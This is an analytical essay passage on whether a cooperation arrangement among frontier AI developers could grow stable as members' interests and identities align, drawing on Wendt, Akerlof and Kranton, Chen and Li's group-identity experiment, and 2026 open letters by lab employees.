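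The White House Accord does not change competition law. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, and a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by hosting the signing of an agreement. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The accord might make federal officials less inclined to sue over the standards meetings it provides for, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. Registering a joint testing project under the 1984 law would protect developers more reliably.

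## Do members' interests and identities come to align with the arrangement?

The threat of expulsion deters a company from cheating only while someone can carry it out. An arrangement would be more stable if its members came to want what it requires of them. Some political scientists and economists think this can happen, and in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of rival AI developers signed a letter that seemed to be a sign of it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company cooperates because it wants to or because it is afraid to stop.

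### Three reasons to keep the rules

A developer that promptly reports its security incidents to its rivals may do so only because it fears what they would do if they caught it hiding one.

A member's interests may also change after it joins. Perhaps it has hired 40 people to study the other members' reports, built its monitoring tools on the shared data and advertised its membership to customers. All of that would lose value if the arrangement collapsed, so the company will spend money to keep it going even if nobody would punish it for leaving. This is still self-interest, though, and its support could end as soon as a better database goes on sale.

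Third, the company's people may regard the rules as part of who they are. An engineer who thinks of herself as a safety researcher may report an incident because she would be ashamed to hide it.

| Why the company complies | A test | What would point to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| It fears punishment | Look for incidents that no rival could have seen | It reported far fewer of these than of visible incidents |
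| Its staff, data or reputation depend on the arrangement | See what happens when a cheap substitute appears | It stayed while leaving was free, then left once its investment lost value |
| Its people identify with the rules | Look again after the founders have left and cheating is cheap | New managers and staff still report what nobody else could find |

An embedded evaluator with access to old logs could run the first test. If a company had reported 19 of 20 incidents that outsiders could see but only 12 of 30 that they couldn't, it was probably reporting out of fear of being caught. Nasdaq's dealers failed a similar test, since they called their pricing rule an "ethic" but ignored it when they traded anonymously.

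The third test takes longer. Google may be an early case, because Demis Hassabis stopped running its AI work in August 2026. But one departure is weak evidence, because a new executive may also face a different market.

### How cooperation might change what members want

The best-known argument that cooperation changes its participants is about states. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, disputed the view that states must distrust each other because no authority stands above them. He argued that interests depend on identities, and that states acquire identities from how they treat one another. One state makes a gesture, such as withdrawing troops, and the other guesses what it means and responds. After many such exchanges, each has a fairly stable idea of the other and of its own role in the relationship.

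Wendt described three kinds of relationship between states. In a competitive one, each state counts the other's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic one, each cares only about its own gains. In a cooperative one, each sees the other's security as partly its own responsibility, which makes free riding less likely.

In the repeated game, a firm cooperates because it values future payoffs, and what it wants never changes. Wendt thought that states that start cooperating for selfish reasons may gradually come to want different things. His example was Western Europe, where four decades of cooperation might have created a European identity that would survive the end of the Soviet threat. European institutions did outlast the Soviet Union, but they also remained useful to their members, so their survival doesn't show whether the members' identities had changed.

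He acknowledged that the process is slow and doesn't work well between states that see each other's gains as losses. The second limit is a serious problem for AI developers, who are trying to stay ahead of one another.

A quicker but riskier route is for one side to deliberately make a large concession and treat its opponent as a partner. Wendt's example was Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and made unequal arms cuts to take away the West's reasons for distrust. This works only if the other side responds in kind. Anthropic made a modest gesture of this sort when it promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI soon made a similar one.

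Checkel (2004) distinguished strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion as ways international institutions can affect their members. A member that calculates responds to rewards and punishments. One that plays a role does what its position requires without weighing the benefits each time. In normative suasion, argument convinces people that a rule is right. Checkel linked this to the deepest cooperation, in which preferences or identities change. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel 2005) examined the conditions under which members internalise new roles or interests.

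Role playing is easy to mistake for conviction. An engineer may file every incident report while she works on the safety team but stop thinking about incidents when she moves to sales. Following people who change jobs would help distinguish role playing from conviction.

### Identity as part of a person's payoff

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, put identity into the mathematics that economists use for ordinary choices. They wrote person j's utility, or overall satisfaction, as

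U_j = U_j(a_j, a_−j, I_j),

where a_j stands for the person's own actions, a_−j for everyone else's, and I_j for the person's identity or self-image. Identity depends on which social categories people belong to, how well they fit the ideal for those categories, and whether they and others behave as members should. Akerlof and Kranton called these expectations "prescriptions". They avoided the word "norms" because economists often use it for rules that people obey to escape punishment, whereas people mostly follow prescriptions to preserve their view of themselves.

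Their simplest model has two people, and it fits an AI laboratory quite well. Suppose an engineer discovers a fault in an AI model just before release. He earns 0 if he reports it and 6 if he hides it, because hiding it means his bonus arrives on time. He thinks of himself as a safety researcher, so he also loses some self-respect, s, if he hides the fault.

A colleague who finds out loses 3 because his conduct reflects on the profession they share. If she complains, she recovers the 3 but loses 1, and he loses 5. She complains because she recovers more than she loses. Akerlof and Kranton assume that the colleague always sees what happened. The last column adds the case where she doesn't.

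| Cost to his self-respect (s) | Payoff from hiding if she finds out | Payoff from hiding if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 − 0 − 5 = 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 − 2 − 5 = −1 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 − 7 − 5 = −6 | −1 |

With no self-respect at stake, the engineer hides the fault whether or not his colleague would find out. At s = 2, he reports it only if his colleague would find out. At s = 7, he reports it either way.

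In the model, a company can also weaken a professional norm without changing anyone's beliefs. If the colleague fears that complaining will damage her career, her cost of complaining may rise from 1 to 4. She then says nothing, and the engineer with s = 2 hides the fault. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made their former colleagues more afraid to complain.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody can observe s directly, so one can explain almost any honest act afterwards by assuming that the person would have felt terrible about doing otherwise. Experiments help by varying group membership and measuring what people then do with money.

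### An experiment with paintings and money

In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2009) report such an experiment at the University of Michigan. They held 36 sessions with 566 people, mostly students, and used the results from 562.

In the main version, participants looked at five pairs of paintings, each with one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky, and said which they preferred. The researchers used their answers to form two groups. Members of each group then had ten minutes to chat online about which artist had painted each of two more pictures, with a reward for each right answer. Next, participants divided tokens between pairs of other participants. When only one of the pair was in their own group, they gave that person more, and the difference was 32% to 38% of the tokens.

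The last stage tested whether participants would favour their group at their own expense. They played two-person games in which, for example, a player could give up money to help the other player or pay to hurt them. Each participant made one decision for a partner from their own group and another for a partner from the other group. Other participants played the games without any groups.

From these choices, Chen and Li estimated how much weight people put on their partner's earnings compared with their own. A positive weight means they were willing to give something up for the partner, and a negative one means envy.

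| | Partner from own group | No groups | Partner from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight when the participant earned more | 0.474 | 0.427 | 0.323 |
| Weight when the participant earned less | −0.008 | −0.049 | −0.112 |

These weights imply that people who were ahead would give up a dollar if a member of their own group gained at least $1.11, or if a member of the other group gained at least about $2.10. People who were behind would pay about 10 cents to take a dollar from a member of the other group, but less than one cent to take it from a member of their own, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero.

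Participants were about 19 percentage points more likely to reward good behaviour, and about 13 points less likely to punish bad behaviour, when the other person was in their own group.

The drop in envy may be the most relevant result for AI developers, because envy resembles the concern with relative position that Wendt thought made cooperation hard. If researchers at rival companies saw themselves as one group, a competitor's lead might bother them less. But forgiving a fellow member's misconduct could weaken an arrangement that depends on punishment. The evidence on whether people are more forgiving of their own group is mixed, since Chen and Li cite another experiment in which people punished unfair offers from their own group more heavily.

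Group loyalty was easy to create. Assigning people to groups by having them draw coloured slips from envelopes worked as well as sorting them by taste. The online chat made people report feeling closer to their group, but it clearly changed their behaviour in only one of the 24 games.

The loyalty may also have been short-lived. When participants played the games straight after being assigned to groups, 56% treated the two groups differently, compared with 39% when the chat and the token exercise came first. Chen and Li suspected that the effect fades with time, but they had not designed the experiment to test this, and the difference was only weakly significant. If the effect does wear off within an hour, we can learn little from it about a standards body that has to last for decades.

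### Why a company is not a large person

The participants in this experiment decided for themselves, with a few dollars at stake. Delaying a model can cost a developer's shareholders hundreds of millions of dollars, and the people who would be ashamed of releasing it early may not take part in the decision. The company can also reassign a reluctant engineer and give the job to someone with fewer doubts.

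Wendt recognised a similar problem with states. He compared them to individuals throughout his article, but admitted in a note that the comparison was "merely suggestive" and that a full theory would need to explain how groups and organisations behave. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’* criticises him for neglecting changes inside states, which can alter a government's intentions whatever its neighbours do.

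Companies can change even faster. A board can replace a chief executive in an afternoon, and a sale of shares brings in owners who took no part in the original bargain. Staff turn over too. If a fifth of a laboratory's employees leave each year, only about a third of the original staff remain after five years. Their replacements will not have lived through the event that started the cooperation, so the company has to teach them why cooperation matters. INPO did something like this by training people at every level of the nuclear industry, which helped create the professional culture that Rees described.

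Employees' identities can still affect a company when those employees are hard to replace. A developer that needs 50 particular researchers has to consider what would make them resign. This gives the researchers some influence, but only because keeping them serves the company's interests, and they lose it if the company finds it can do without them.

### The evidence of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller rivals published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

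The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). CNN's headline overstated the request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately described them as asking for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary.

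OpenAI and Anthropic's leadership both backed the open letter from frontier lab employees. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI issued a statement (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work, but it did not commit to slowing down.

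It is encouraging that so many people from competing companies signed the same letter, but fear and self-interest explain the request about as well as a shared identity does. Signing took a few minutes, most of the signatories' employers had no reason to object, and everyone was still alarmed by the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying that the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A company that cared only about profit might also want the government to make its competitors slow down.

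A different letter is better evidence that employees' loyalties can extend beyond their own company. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 people at the two companies signed "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the deal Anthropic had rejected, so the signatories were supporting a competitor's position against their own companies' commercial interests.

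OpenAI made its own agreement with the Defense Department, so a shared identity among staff evidently does not decide what companies do when executives want a contract.

Researchers who move between laboratories could spread common habits and friendships. Amanda Askell was at OpenAI when she wrote her 2019 paper on cooperation, and she later joined Anthropic. But researchers who leave can also start competitors, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and as Ilya Sutskever, another signatory of the July letter, did when he left to start Safe Superintelligence. The overall effect is hard to judge because there seems to be no public comparison of whether laboratories that exchange more staff also share more safety information.

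The strongest evidence against a change of identity comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company removed its pledge to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Its founders were still in charge, and one might have expected its staff to identify with such a rule more closely than staff at other developers. The Future of Life Institute later urged the company to restore the pledge.

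A respectable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may hand its lead to less careful ones, leaving the world no safer. Amodei's September essay relied on a similar point. The pledge was Anthropic's own, so dropping it did not break an agreement with competitors. Anthropic's people may identify with the goal of safe AI without feeling bound by a particular rule. But that is awkward for any shared arrangement, because members who are loyal only to the goal can always decide that it now requires them to break the rules.

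Commercial conflict also continued. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access in 2025. Willison reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open models, and that Amodei instead called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Companies can disagree about such things and still cooperate on safety, so the conflict alone doesn't settle whether their interests have come to align with the arrangement.

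The dispute over evaluators' reports comes closer to testing how the companies behave when unobserved. Reuters reported that both companies privately sought strict control over publication after publicly endorsing evaluators' independence. Anthropic disputed this. If Reuters was right, the companies behaved better in public than in private, as one would expect if they complied out of fear.

The companies still seem to cooperate out of calculated self-interest, while some of their employees share a professional identity that extends beyond their employer. This could change, since most of the arrangements were less than six months old in December 2026 and Wendt was describing a process that had taken Western Europe forty years.

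### Loyal to the public or to the industry?

Executives from rival laboratories who meet every month may also start to see themselves as colleagues under attack from journalists, regulators and smaller competitors. They would then cooperate reliably, but partly at the public's expense, as the Nasdaq dealers did.

Chen and Li's results give some reason to worry about this. Compared with people who played without groups, participants earned significantly less with a partner from the other group and slightly more with a partner from their own, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gap therefore came from treating outsiders worse. The comparison is loose because the outsiders in the experiment were other students, not customers or citizens. Still, when a developer forgives a rival for hiding an incident, the rival benefits and people outside the industry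 bear the risk.

The July letter can be read either way. Its signatories asked for government help, which an industry uniting against outsiders would not normally do. But they were employees of frontier developers, so the group left out the evaluators, academics and members of the public who might see the industry's interests differently.

It would be safer if employees identified with safety research as a profession, because that profession includes people at METR, universities and government institutes who gain nothing from a laboratory's sales. A standards body could encourage this by putting outsiders on the teams that investigate incidents and rotating its own staff through organisations that don't build models. It could then watch what members do about a fault that all their models share. Disclosing it would embarrass every member and give none an advantage over the others, so prompt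 disclosure would be good evidence that their loyalty extends beyond the industry.
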